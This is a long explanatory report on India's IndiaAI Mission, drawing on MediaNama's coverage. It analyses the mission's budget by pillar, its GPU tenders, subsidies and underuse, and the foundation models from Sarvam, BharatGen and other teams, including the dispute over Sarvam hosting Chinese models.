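# MediaNama's reporting on the IndiaAI Mission, its compute tenders and its foundation models

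## The IndiaAI Mission and how MediaNama covers it

The IndiaAI Mission is the Indian government's five-year programme for artificial intelligence. The Cabinet approved it on 7 March 2024 with an outlay of ₹10,371.92 crore (about ₹104 billion, or roughly US$1.25 billion at the exchange rate of the time). MediaNama, an Indian publication on technology policy, has reported on the programme's funding, computing subsidies and datasets platform.

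Much of the programme depends on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many calculations in parallel. Developers use them to train and run AI models. The government wants Indian teams to use these chips to build foundation models, which are large models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) is in charge of the IndiaAI Mission, and a unit also called IndiaAI does the daily work. According to *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, a notice on the Prime Minister's website, PMINDIA, this "IndiaAI" Independent Business Division sits under the Digital India Corporation, a not-for-profit company that MeitY set up. In May 2025, the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser described it simply as a division under MeitY. The shared name can mislead readers,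 because when MeitY reports that IndiaAI has received a sum of money, it means the unit rather than the programme.

### The seven pillars

The Cabinet divided the mission into seven "pillars". The largest is for compute, meaning access to GPUs. Its original target was at least 10,000 GPUs, provided through public-private partnership, along with an online marketplace for AI services and pre-trained models. Private cloud companies, rather than the state, buy and own most of the chips. MeitY admits these companies to a panel of approved suppliers at agreed prices, without promising them orders, in a process called empanelment. The government then pays up to 40% of an eligible user's bill. By February 2026 it counted more than 38,000 GPUs as "onboarded", meaning suppliers had committed them to the scheme.

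The second pillar, the IndiaAI Innovation Centre, is for building large multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and models for particular sectors. The pillar has changed its name, so documents from different years may label it differently. Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI driven governance through collaboration and innovation*, a page on a government information portal, lists it as "Foundation Models", adds small language models to its scope and gives "sovereign AI capabilities" as an aim.

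Startup financing is for companies in what the government calls deep tech, from idea to commercial product. In December 2024, MeitY was still consulting on how to support them. FutureSkills pays for fellowships, teaching laboratories in smaller cities and more AI courses. At that time, MeitY put the number of fellowships at 400 for undergraduate engineers and 500 for master's students each year, and it had picked 27 sites for the laboratories, including Gorakhpur, Imphal and Leh.

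The Application Development Initiative starts with problems that ministries and state departments submit. Its first open challenge, in August 2024, drew 900 applications in fields such as health care, farming and disaster management. The Datasets Platform, which opened in March 2025 as AIKosh, is meant to give startups and researchers one place to find non-personal data.

The last pillar, Safe & Trusted AI, covers tools, self-assessment checklists and governance frameworks. *Indian MPs are also curious about AI*, a survey of parliamentary questions by the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, reports that a committee had chosen eight projects for this pillar from over 2,000 proposals by the end of 2024. One project, at IIT Jodhpur, is on machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular training data from a trained model. Another, from Civic Data Labs, is an open-source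 toolkit for auditing algorithms with public participation.

The funding split comes from MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a written answer to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament.

| Pillar | Allocation (₹ crore) | Share of outlay |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre (foundation models) | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
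| FutureSkills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application development | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets platform | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Total | 10,371.92 | 100% |

Compute, models and startup finance together take 82% of the planned budget. The plan gives compute 223 times as much as safety, and overheads five times as much as safety. If the eight safety projects split their pillar's whole budget equally, each would get about ₹2.6 crore over the life of the programme. These figures are based on planned five-year ceilings, and MeitY was still presenting the same split to Parliament in February 2026.

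Sahdev (2026) criticised the split in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, an opinion piece for the daily newspaper The Pioneer. He compared computing power to a stove and data to ingredients, and argued that governments should ask whether anything they subsidise would happen anyway. In his view, computing gets cheaper every year without India's help, but nobody else will collect data in India's many languages.

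Sahdev writes as though India were buying chips that will be close to scrap in about eight years, but private providers own most of them and bear that loss. His test still applies, because a rental subsidy also goes to something whose price, by his account, is falling. The best reply is probably that a startup that needs a thousand GPUs this year gains nothing from low prices in 2030. A catalogue of existing public datasets also costs far less than a large GPU cluster, so a gap between the two budget lines was always likely, though it may not have needed to be as wide as 44 to 2.

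### MediaNama and its editor

Nikhil Pahwa founded MediaNama in 2008 and still edits it. He previously edited ContentSutra, another Indian digital-media publication. The page *Sunil Abraham and MediaNama*, on a website that collects press mentions of the policy researcher Sunil Abraham, describes MediaNama as a publication on technology policy, media, telecommunications and internet governance that pays close attention to regulatory processes. Pahwa says MediaNama's capacity-building events have reached over 15,000 people. Some of these events lead to articles, such as a 2017 privacy conference in Bangalore that led to at least two on AI regulation.

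Pahwa is a campaigner and an investor as well as a journalist. In 2015 he led the SaveTheInternet.in campaign for net neutrality (the rule that internet providers treat all traffic alike). He also co-founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group, and chaired it until 2018. He discloses on his CV that he founded an AI company, Preasy.ai, in 2025, advises Saka Ventures in New York and Clairva.ai in Singapore, and has invested in the startups Irasus Technologies, Power Gummies, Vanity Wagon and Zoop. He writes a monthly column for the Economic Times and says on his website that he gives private briefings on AI to company leaders.

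None of these companies is among the twelve developers the government had named by February 2026 to build Indian models, so the disclosures show no direct stake in that part of the mission. The editor's disclosed business interests in the AI industry are still relevant to his publication's coverage of state subsidies for that industry.

This account relies on secondhand descriptions of MediaNama's stories on the mission, all from veda.ng, a personal website that drew on several of them in August 2026 without giving headlines or reporters. One story, dated 4 April 2026, covers the money that IndiaAI had received. The others, undated on veda.ng, cover the subsidy for the startup Sarvam AI, privacy on AIKosh, and a warning from the Takshashila Institution, a policy think tank in Bangalore, that subsidised compute would go underused. The table lists the April story with earlier MediaNama articles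 on AI and on access to publicly funded research. A dash marks a missing headline or name.

| Date | Headline | Reporter | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2014 | *Indian Govt Looks to Provide Free Access to Publicly-Funded Research Works* | Riddhi Mukherjee | A draft open-access policy from two science departments |
| 18 October 2017 | *#NAMAprivacy: Challenges in Understanding and Regulating AI and Privacy* | Aroon Deep | Complex algorithms and proxy data |
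| 18 October 2017 | *#NAMAprivacy: Regulating Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* | Aroon Deep | Bias and fairness |
| 8 December 2023 | *Navigating the Complexities of Open Source AI* | Kamya Pandey | A debate at a Carnegie India summit |
| 16 April 2025 | *Meta Hopes India's DPDP Act and Copyright Provisions Can Attract AI Data Centres* | – | Data protection and copyright law as a draw for AI investment |
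| 4 April 2026 | – | – | Money received by IndiaAI |

The first five are on the Abraham website because Abraham appears in them, so they are not a representative sample of what MediaNama publishes. The site also lists two more, one on online gaming (2022) and one on Abraham's move to Facebook (2020).

### From document to story

Reporters who cover the mission have four main kinds of documents to work from, and each is good evidence for only some things.

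The earliest sources are the tender documents, beginning with the request for GPU suppliers that MeitY published on the government's procurement portal on 16 August 2024. Digital India Corporation's *MeitY accelerates empanelment of agencies to provide AI compute and services* records that over 50 providers came to a meeting that month, and that MeitY then issued corrigenda (formal amendments to a tender) which moved the deadline to November. Nineteen companies had bid when it closed. Such documents show a reporter what the government asked for, on what terms, and when the terms changed. They don't show whether orders followed, and a company can win a place on the panel without ever renting out a chip. Inc42, an Indian startup news outlet, ran *Reliance Jio, Other GPU L1 Bidders In IndiaAI Mission To Get Workloads* under a headline that promised the winning bidders work "soon", but the firm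 fact in the story was that ten companies had offered GPUs at the lowest price bid.

Written answers in Parliament give more detail. Members of either house can question a ministry, and the houses publish the replies. CeRAI found about 80 to 100 questions on AI from the winter session of 2024 by searching both houses' websites for terms such as "IndiaAI Mission" and reading the lists of questions. Some replies are precise. In one to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the government gave separate figures for the GPUs that bidders had offered (18,693) and those already installed (14,461).

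Some of MeitY's replies to Parliament don't fully answer the question. In December 2024 Rajani Ashokrao Patil, a member of the Rajya Sabha, asked how much of the mission's money each pillar had used and when the 10,000 GPUs would be in place. MeitY gave the allocation for each pillar but no spending figures. On the GPUs, it gave the dates of the tender and the number of bids, without a timetable for deployment. Three months later another member asked how the government would keep the process transparent after it had approved the suppliers. In *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025), MeitY pointed to a new online portal, a pre-bid meeting and "adequate publicity". A reporter can fairly write that the ministry gave no spending figure when asked for one, but would need other evidence to write that it had spent nothing.

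Some of that evidence is in the budget papers, which give an initial estimate for each year, a revised estimate made during the year and, later, the actual figure. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) used them to show that the government had cut its 2025–26 estimate for the mission from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore. That comparison has only a single line for the mission, so it does not show which pillar lost the money. The actual figures are also published late, with the one for 2024–25 appearing in the budget of February 2026.

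A companion document, the outcome budget, sets targets. CeRAI's *Announcements on AI in the 2025-26 Union Budget* highlighted three for that year: 20 units to curate data inside central ministries, 80 laboratories and funding for 25 startups. Reporters can compare these targets with later results. Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology also examines MeitY's spending requests each year and publishes its recommendations. ThePrint reported that in March 2026 the committee called it "a matter of concern" that MeitY could not persuade the finance ministry to grant the funds it needed at the start of the year. Such criticism is stronger material than a press release because it comes from legislators who can see the ministry's accounts.

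Official statements are the quickest source but need the most care. *Democratising AI in India* (2026), an explainer from the government's Press Information Bureau (PIB), opens with a short list of achievements, starting with the number of GPUs onboarded. It is sound evidence of what the government claimed on 10 February 2026, but the bureau did not report how many of those GPUs were being used.

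MediaNama's article of 4 April 2026 went beyond the headline GPU count to examine IndiaAI's funding. According to veda.ng, it started from Unstarred Question 1668 in the Rajya Sabha, a type of question that ministers answer only in writing. MeitY's reply of 13 February repeated the GPU count, and its annex listed the allocation by pillar, the numbers of users and the money IndiaAI had received each year. MediaNama reported that IndiaAI had received ₹400.94 crore by 9 February 2026, or 3.9% of the outlay. It also discussed the far larger sums, in the tens of billions of dollars, that Amazon and Microsoft had committed to cloud and AI in India.

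Anyone with the annex can repeat the arithmetic. But the amount that reached compute, safety or any other pillar can't be worked out from it, because MeitY gave allocations by pillar but receipts only by year. MeitY's figure also left out the last seven weeks of India's 2025–26 financial year, which ended on 31 March, before MediaNama's story appeared.

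## GPU tenders and subsidised compute

Ministers usually measure the IndiaAI Mission's progress in GPUs, and the number they quote has grown from about 18,000 in January 2025 to more than 38,000. But a GPU count can refer to any of five stages. A company offers GPUs in a bid. They are onboarded once the company commits them to the scheme, and installed once they are running in a data centre, which may be months later. IndiaAI then allocates some of them to approved projects, and those GPUs are in use only when a project's team runs work on them. In early 2026, the number in use seems to have been about a fifth of the number onboarded.

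The counts also give very different chips equal weight. In the first tender, an hour on Nvidia's small L4 cost ₹50, while an hour on its H100, a chip for training large models, cost ₹140 to ₹252 depending on the version. The scheme counts other kinds of AI chip from Amazon, Intel and Google as GPUs too.

### The first tender

After MeitY's call for suppliers in August 2024, companies complained at a pre-bid meeting in September that the terms were too restrictive for smaller businesses, according to Inc42's *IndiaAI Mission*. The ministry then lowered the minimum turnover for bidders and adjusted the chip specifications.

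Thirteen of the nineteen bidders passed the first checks and presented their proposals to a technical committee, according to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). Ten qualified, and IndiaAI opened their price bids on 22 January 2025. The ten included Jio Platforms and Tata Communications, which belong to two of India's largest business groups, and specialist cloud firms such as E2E Networks and Yotta.

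The companies bid separately for 30 kinds of machine, and for rental by the hour or for one, six or twelve months. The lowest bid for each machine became its L1 price. That bidder joined the panel first, and the others could join for that machine only by matching the price. E2E Networks, for example, bid lowest for a single H100 SXM, the version of the H100 built for large servers, at ₹170 an hour on demand or ₹130 with a year's reservation. A place on the panel lasts 36 months, and the two sides can agree to extend it by 12.

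Communications Today's *The IndiaAI GPU procurement makes progress* reported that MeitY had assigned the first workloads to the lowest (L1) bidders.

This method pushes prices down only where companies compete. A server with eight H100 SXMs cost ₹1,360 an hour, exactly eight times the price of a single H100 SXM. But a server with eight A100s, an older chip, cost ₹3,322 an hour from Locuz Enterprise Solutions. That is ₹415 per chip, although E2E had bid ₹136 for a single A100 of the same type. Locuz probably had no competitor for the eight-A100 server.

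The official discounts are also less reliable than they look. MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025), a reply to Parliament, gives an average discount of 42% from market prices. The ministry's price tables list one H100 SXM at a market price of ₹480 an hour, but a server with eight at ₹11,208, or about ₹1,401 per chip. E2E's bid of ₹170 per chip therefore appears as a 65% discount in one row and 88% in the next.

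The ten companies offered 18,693 GPUs, nearly twice the target of 10,000. In February 2025, MeitY counted 14,461 of them as installed in data centres. Six weeks later, it told the Rajya Sabha that suppliers had offered 14,517 GPUs at L1 rates, meaning they had accepted the lowest price. The totals are similar, but the second doesn't measure how many GPUs were installed.

### The later rounds

IndiaAI kept the panel open so that suppliers could add GPUs and it could get new prices. Inc42 reported second-round bids for about 18,000 GPUs, of which IndiaAI's chief executive expected 15,000 to pass evaluation. The final number was 15,916, which, with 18,417 from the first round, made the total of 34,333 reported in Digital Terminal's *IndiaAI Mission Marks Milestone as National Compute Capacity Surpasses 34,000 GPUs*. Three of the seven second-round bidders were already on the panel, so the number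 of suppliers rose from 10 to 14.

By July 2025 the official count was 34,381, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025). ICAI's *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost* reported that a third round added about 3,850 units, including 1,050 of Google's Trillium TPUs. The sum, 38,231, is the figure a minister gave the Lok Sabha, the lower house, in March 2026, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38000 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). The match suggests that the official total is the sum of the tender results, without subtracting chips that suppliers delivered late or not at all.

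Just over 17,300 GPUs had been installed by June 2025, only about half of the 34,333, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*, which cited the Economic Times. No later installation count seems to be public.

In February 2026 the Takshashila Institution wrote that MeitY was looking for another 25,000 GPUs, mainly Nvidia's newer B200. *Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender* reports that nine companies then passed the technical stage of a fourth round. Yotta proposed 17,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. Bidders complained that rising costs and short contracts made large investments hard to sustain. Suppliers have to pay for the chips at the start, but the longest rental in the first round's price list was twelve months, and a place on the panel does not guarantee orders.

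### Who can rent, and at what price

The compute portal opened on 6 March 2025. Agrawal (2025), in *Govt opens portals to fuel India's AI mission*, reported that it gave access to more than 14,000 GPUs from ten companies. Students, researchers, startups, small businesses and government bodies may apply, but each group has its own conditions. For example, according to Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India*, a startup needs official recognition and AI experience, and a researcher needs an h-index of at least 5 (five papers with at least five citations each) or an equivalent citation record.

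An applicant registers with a government digital identity, uploads documents for an official to verify, and then submits a project proposal with an estimated bill. IndiaAI automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours, about 26 days on an eight-GPU server. Larger requests go to a committee, which accepts them from the 1st to the 25th of each month and publishes its decisions on the 10th of the next. If the committee keeps to this timetable, a large request takes between two and six weeks, plus the time for registration. Approval lapses if the user doesn't start within 30 days.

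In February 2025 MeitY gave the average price as ₹115.85 per GPU-hour. After the full 40% subsidy, the user pays the supplier about ₹69.50. Later official statements, including one from PIB in February 2026, give the price as ₹65.

veda.ng reads the ₹65 as a price for entry-level chips. More likely it is the average that a subsidised user pays across all types. MeitY gave it as an average in July 2025, next to a price of ₹92 for an H100, and ₹92 is what remains of the second round's L1 price for an H100 SXM, ₹153, after a 40% subsidy. Cheaper bids in that round may explain part of the drop from ₹69.50 to ₹65. They can't explain it neatly, though, because Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) still put the average L1 price at nearly ₹115 after three rounds.

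Teams that build foundation models may get better terms. A person "directly familiar with the development" told Outlook Business that these projects receive a 100% subsidy on compute, and that the 40% rate is for other work, such as running finished models. The figures reported for Sarvam AI, the best-known case, don't match that account. According to veda.ng, MediaNama cited the Economic Times in reporting that Sarvam received a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore on a compute bill of ₹246.71 crore, or 40%. Either Sarvam's terms were different, or some other support covered the rest.

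### Whether the GPUs stand idle

The strongest evidence of low GPU use comes from the government. IndiaAI wrote to its suppliers about the GPUs they had committed, and the Economic Times reported the figures, which veda.ng repeats. Of 33,099 committed GPUs, IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 to users, who were running 7,418, or 22% of those committed. telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (4 March 2026) also put use at a fifth and probably drew on the same figures.

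Takshashila reported in February 2026 that just over 300 users were using 15,114 GPUs. That is twice the letter's figure for GPUs in use and more than its figure for GPUs assigned. Takshashila may have counted allocated GPUs as in use, or the two sources may describe different months. The table compares these figures with the earlier ones.

| Date | GPUs | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
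| 7 February 2025 | 18,693 | Offered | MeitY |
| 7 February 2025 | 14,461 | Installed | MeitY |
| 21 March 2025 | 14,517 | Offered at L1 prices | Rajya Sabha |
| 30 May 2025 | 34,333 | Onboarded | Digital Terminal |
| June 2025 | Over 17,300 | Installed | Outlook Business |
| July 2025 | 34,381 | Onboarded | Lokmat Times |
| February 2026 | 15,114 | "In use", possibly allocated | Takshashila Institution |
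| Letter, date unclear | 33,099 | Committed | veda.ng |
| Letter, date unclear | 12,638 | Allocated | veda.ng |
| Letter, date unclear | 7,418 | In use | veda.ng |
| 25 March 2026 | 38,231 | Onboarded | IANS |

Some of the 33,099 GPUs may be unused because they never reached a data centre, and telecomlive lists slow deployment as one cause of the low use. If the 17,300 GPUs installed by June 2025 were the only ones working, the 7,418 in use would be 43% of them. The true share is probably between 22% and 43%, since suppliers presumably kept installing GPUs after that June.

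Suppliers have other customers and may be renting them the GPUs that the scheme doesn't use. None of the published figures covers these commercial rentals, so "unused by the mission" fits the evidence better than "idle". However, by October 2026 suppliers were asking for new buyers, which they would have little reason to do if they had plenty of other customers.

In August 2026 the government published a different measure, the number of GPU-hours it had sanctioned. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reported 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU-hours for 237 projects. The 38,231 onboarded GPUs could supply that in about ten days if they ran day and night. Users may have run fewer hours than IndiaAI approved.

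But that comparison is probably unfair to the mission, because the 93.18 lakh hours can't include everything. Sarvam's reported grant of 4,096 H100s for six months comes to about 179 lakh GPU-hours, nearly twice the official total for all projects. The official total also looks too low for the subsidy allocated so far, which *Number of Our Users*, an undated page on IndiaAI's compute portal, puts at about ₹1,326 crore. Spread over 93.18 lakh hours, that would be more than ₹1,400 an hour, over eight times the full on-demand price of an H100 SXM in the first tender. The most likely explanation is that the hours cover ordinary subsidised projects, while the rupee total also covers large grants for foundation models.

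### Why use is low

Takshashila suspects that the approval process is at fault. In its 2025 warning, which MediaNama reported, it blamed difficulties over eligibility. In a later paper, it argues that users of the subsidy save money but lose time, and proposes vouchers that users could spend on any compliant cloud. In return, they would have to share the resulting models and datasets openly.

The letter gives this argument some support. About 20,500 committed GPUs had no user, compared with about 5,200 that had a user but weren't running, so most of the shortfall arose before allocation. Slow approvals could explain this, but so could a shortage of applicants. Distinguishing between the two would require the number of applications, the number refused and the average wait. Slow approvals can't explain the 5,200 GPUs whose users already had permission.

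Money is another possible cause, and telecomlive mentions the finances of the companies that use the scheme. The 237 projects average about 39,300 GPU-hours each. At ₹115.85 an hour, a project of that size costs ₹45.5 lakh, and after the full subsidy the user still owes about ₹27 lakh. A young company may struggle to pay that. Government entities were the largest group of users in March 2026, with 78 of the 190 approved projects. Startups and small businesses had 46, and early-stage startups had 30.

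Some users want steadier access to GPUs than the scheme gives them. Abhijeet Kate of the consultancy digiCloud Solutions told Singh (*India's AI compute race*, 2026) that more than 60% of the startups requesting access want GPUs for inference, which means running a finished model for customers. Kate said these companies often promise their customers fixed prices for long periods, so they need steady access more than a low hourly rate. Kate also complained of a seven-day limit on leases for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The price lists offer reservations of up to a year, so the limit presumably applies only to some users.

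Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that a major portion of the GPUs suits inference better than training the most advanced models. That seems wrong, at least for the first round, whose 18,693 GPUs included 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s by Business Standard's count. Developers use both chips to train large models, and together they made up 77% of the total. Subbarao is more convincing when he complains about reliability, saying that researchers can't yet plan around the service they get.

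Officials answer that demand will come. IndiaAI's chief executive expects the country to need more than 100,000 GPUs, as *India AI Mission CEO highlights plans to scale GPU capacity beyond 100000* reported. Raghav Chadha, an opposition member of the Rajya Sabha, complained that a pool of about 34,000 was too small to train advanced models, according to Free Press Journal's *GPU Shortage Could Choke Data Centre Expansion*.

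A pool of GPUs can be underused and still be too small for training a large model. The 38,231 GPUs are spread across 14 suppliers, an average of about 2,700 each. A team training a large model needs thousands of chips wired closely together in one place, so small groups of GPUs scattered across other companies' data centres are of little help. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India told Singh that the government should concentrate its subsidised GPUs on a few strong teams. Subbarao would rather start with a basic allocation for researchers working on safety and on India's languages.

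### The position in October 2026

By October 2026 the government had accepted an industry request to let suppliers sell their GPU capacity worldwide at commercial rates, so that they could stay profitable until Indian demand picked up. A senior official told Business Standard, "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now."

A second official described a larger change in the latest bidding round, which is for 10,000 new GPUs. The government will buy five years of GPU time from the winners and pass it on to startups and researchers as they apply. This shifts the risk that nobody will rent the chips from the suppliers to the state.

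Running 10,000 GPUs for five years would provide 438 million GPU-hours, 47 times what the government had sanctioned for the 237 projects. At ₹115 an hour, that would cost about ₹5,040 crore, more than the ₹4,563 crore that the Cabinet allocated to compute for the whole mission. The official's example prices of ₹57 an hour for an Intel Gaudi 2 and ₹168 for an AMD MI300X would put the total between about ₹2,500 crore and ₹7,360 crore. User payments would cover part of the cost if there are enough users. The contracts would run until at least 2031, two years after the five-year mission ends.

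## Indian foundation models and the AIKosh datasets platform

Most of the mission's compute subsidy goes to teams building foundation models. *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, by Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, cites the news site ThePrint's count of approvals on the compute portal up to 8 October 2026. Nine model builders held ₹1,058 crore of the ₹1,275 crore in committed subsidies, or 83%. Researchers, students and fellows had ₹10.14 crore between them, and for some researchers the subsidy came to ₹18.

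The government calls the builders' models "sovereign", a word that can mean several different things.

### How the government chose the teams

IndiaAI began taking proposals in January 2025 and had received 506 by 30 April, according to NeGD (2025), the government's e-governance division. Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission's Foundational LLMs* reported that, by the IndiaAI chief executive's count, only 43 were for large language models (LLMs), the text models behind chatbots.

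The government picked Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru startup, on 26 April, apparently while proposals were still arriving. It added Soket AI Labs, Gnani.ai and Gan AI by the end of May. In September it added eight more, including BharatGen, Tech Mahindra and Fractal Analytics, according to *From Proposals to Products*, a review by the think tank IMPRI. That brought the total to 12 organisations. ANI reported that the official count had reached 20 proposals by July 2026, for 12 large and 8 small language models. One organisation can submit several proposals, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean eight new teams.

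One public rule of the selection was that the number of winners would depend on how many GPUs India could supply, according to Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models*. The rule doesn't explain why the government preferred these teams. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan object that committees have too much say over a scarce public resource. They want people to judge the process by its transparency and by whether it leaves room for early experiments, as well as by the winners' credentials.

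### What the teams released

The first public launches came in February 2026, when Sarvam, BharatGen and Gnani presented models at a summit in India. The table compares some of the teams' plans with what they have released. Parameters are the numbers a model learns during training, and their total roughly measures its size. A dash marks a missing plan.

| Team | Plan in 2025 | Released by November 2026 |
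|---|---|---|
| Sarvam AI | Open-source model, 120 billion parameters | Models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters |
| Soket AI Labs | Model for defence, health care and education | EKA-1, for maths, code and reasoning |
| Gnani.ai | Voice model, 14 billion parameters | A speech-to-speech model |
| Gan AI | Multilingual model, 70 billion parameters, with speech | Chariot-1, if Chariot is the same company |
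| BharatGen | – | A model with 17 billion parameters |
| ZenteiQ | – | Dhīr, with 2 billion and 5 billion parameters |

Soket and ZenteiQ released their models in early November, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026). Soket's EKA-1 covers English and all 22 languages scheduled in India's constitution. The company's chief executive described it as a model for banking, financial services and cybersecurity, which is quite different from the original plan. ZenteiQ's Dhīr models are small enough to run offline on a phone.

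Chariot Artificial Intelligence, which launched Chariot-1 on 26 November, is very probably Gan AI under a new name. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) describes the company as one of the first four teams selected, but none of the four had that name. Soket had released EKA-1 under its own name three weeks earlier, and ministers were still referring to Sarvam and Gnani by name that year, which leaves Gan AI. Gan had also proposed a multilingual model with speech, and Chariot-1 consists of a language model and a speech generator. The launch report doesn't mention a name change. It doesn't give the language model's size either, so it is unclear whether the team reached 70 billion parameters.

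Chariot's method, IndicShift, maps 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto 350 shared letters, so that a model can use what it learns from one language in another. Language models break text into short pieces called tokens, and a sentence split into more tokens takes more computation to process. Chariot reports up to 2.5 times fewer tokens on Indian text than with OpenAI's GPT tokeniser, and 5% to 8% better performance on Indian languages for the same compute. It also reports that training three sizes of model together was 62% faster than training each separately.

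### What makes a model sovereign

A model could count as sovereign if an Indian team trained it from scratch, if it was trained in India, if Indians own its developer, if its training data is Indian, or if its weights (the trained parameters) are open for anyone to download and run. These tests can give very different results for the same model, as Sarvam's models show.

Sarvam-M, with 24 billion parameters, fails the first test because Sarvam made it by further training Mistral Small, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. The government chose Sarvam to build a different model. For that project, Sarvam promised to build models "from scratch" in three sizes with AI4Bharat, a language research group at IIT Madras. Sarvam co-founder Pratyush Kumar says the company used its subsidised GPUs to train the 105-billion-parameter model from scratch. The GPUs came from Yotta, an Indian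 cloud company, so the model does well on both training tests.

Sarvam's owners include American venture capital firms. Raghavan and Kumar founded the company in 2023, and by March 2026 it had raised $54 million from investors including Khosla Ventures and Lightspeed Venture Partners, according to Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment* (2026).

The data and the equipment are also partly foreign. Nvidia's *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People* describes Sarvam's use of Nvidia's H100 chips, networking, training software and Nemotron datasets. Nvidia says BharatGen also used Nvidia software to train its model from scratch. If the United States cut off supplies, both teams could keep running their existing models, but training new ones would be much harder.

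Each test addresses a different risk. Open weights on Indian machines protect current users from losing access. Training from scratch gives a country people who know how to build a successor, but neither approach does much to secure the supply of chips.

### The dispute over Chinese models

On 16 November 2026, Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that runs models for other companies on GPUs in India. According to Bordoloi's *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (2026), six of its eight models were Chinese and only one was Sarvam's own. The Chinese models came from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba. An online backlash followed, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026).

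The timing was awkward because on 17 November Sarvam's other co-founder, Vivek Raghavan, told a conference that India could become a "digital colony" if it kept renting foreign AI. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We are exporting data and importing intelligence." With Token Factory, customers' data can stay in India, but most of the intelligence is still imported.

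Bordoloi defends the service as a way for Sarvam to pay for its research, but accepts the critics' point that public money is subsidising GPUs that mostly host Chinese models. Kumar denies this, saying Token Factory runs on GPUs that Sarvam bought or rented privately, without government support.

S. Krishnan, MeitY's most senior civil servant, said on 25 November that the ministry saw no misuse by Sarvam, according to webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026). He based this on "what Sarvam has told us" and on people's experience, and didn't mention an audit. He also said the ministry would keep supporting Sarvam as it worked towards a trillion-parameter model. The ministry could settle the question of misuse by publishing which GPUs run the service. Even then, a training subsidy leaves Sarvam with more of its own money for other things, as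 almost any business subsidy does.

Krishnan added that government departments use open-weight models themselves, because the data then stays in the country. *Let's make China work for us, securely* (2026), an opinion piece from July, goes further and argues that a Chinese open-weight model on Indian hardware may be more sovereign than ChatGPT or Claude, since a company under US jurisdiction processes every query sent to those services. This argument is convincing for a bank worried about losing access or about where its data goes, but it is weaker as a long-term plan, because India would still depend on Chinese companies to keep releasing good models. Hosting a model locally also doesn't reveal what its developer trained into it.

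### What Sarvam and BharatGen received

PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) puts Sarvam's "financial and compute support" at ₹246.72 crore. That was its entire compute bill, and the subsidy MediaNama reported covered only 40% of it. In November 2026, Kumar also described the support as a 40% discount, which counts against the earlier report that model builders pay nothing.

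BharatGen, a government-backed project led by IIT Bombay, received an award of ₹988.6 crore, later given as ₹1,058.52 crore, which is at least four times Sarvam's. The later figure is almost the same as the ₹1,058 crore in ThePrint's count, but that is the compute subsidy for all nine builders together. If both figures are right, BharatGen's award must include money for things other than subsidised compute.

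Sarvam's grant of about 179 lakh GPU-hours is larger than the official total of 93.18 lakh for all projects. Its bill of ₹246.72 crore, divided by 179 lakh hours, is about ₹138 an hour, which fits the first-round prices for an H100. Sarvam was therefore probably billed for the full six months, not for fewer hours than it was granted, and the official total seems to leave it out.

Excluding the model builders doesn't fully explain the official total. Everyone else had about ₹217 crore of subsidy in ThePrint's count, which over 93.18 lakh hours is ₹233 an hour, more than the full price of most H100s. Also excluding government departments and state-owned companies, which held 12.5% of all the subsidy, leaves about ₹58 crore, or ₹62 an hour. That is 40% of ₹155, which is very close to the second-round price of an H100. This suggests that the 93.18 lakh hours cover only the smaller grants, though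 the match may be partly luck, since the hours date from July and the subsidies from October.

### Open models or equity

One view is that the public should get the models themselves in return for its money. Raghavan promised that Sarvam would release its subsidised models under permissive open-source licences, which let others use and adapt them freely. The official description of Sarvam's project in *IndiaAI Mission selects three new start-ups* also called the planned model open source. Nvidia describes the 30-billion and 105-billion models as open, so Sarvam appears to have kept its promise.

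The case for open models is strong because other Indian companies can build on them without paying for the same work again, and a model remains available if its developer fails or is bought by a foreign company. But competitors also get the model free, so Sarvam has to earn its money from services such as Token Factory.

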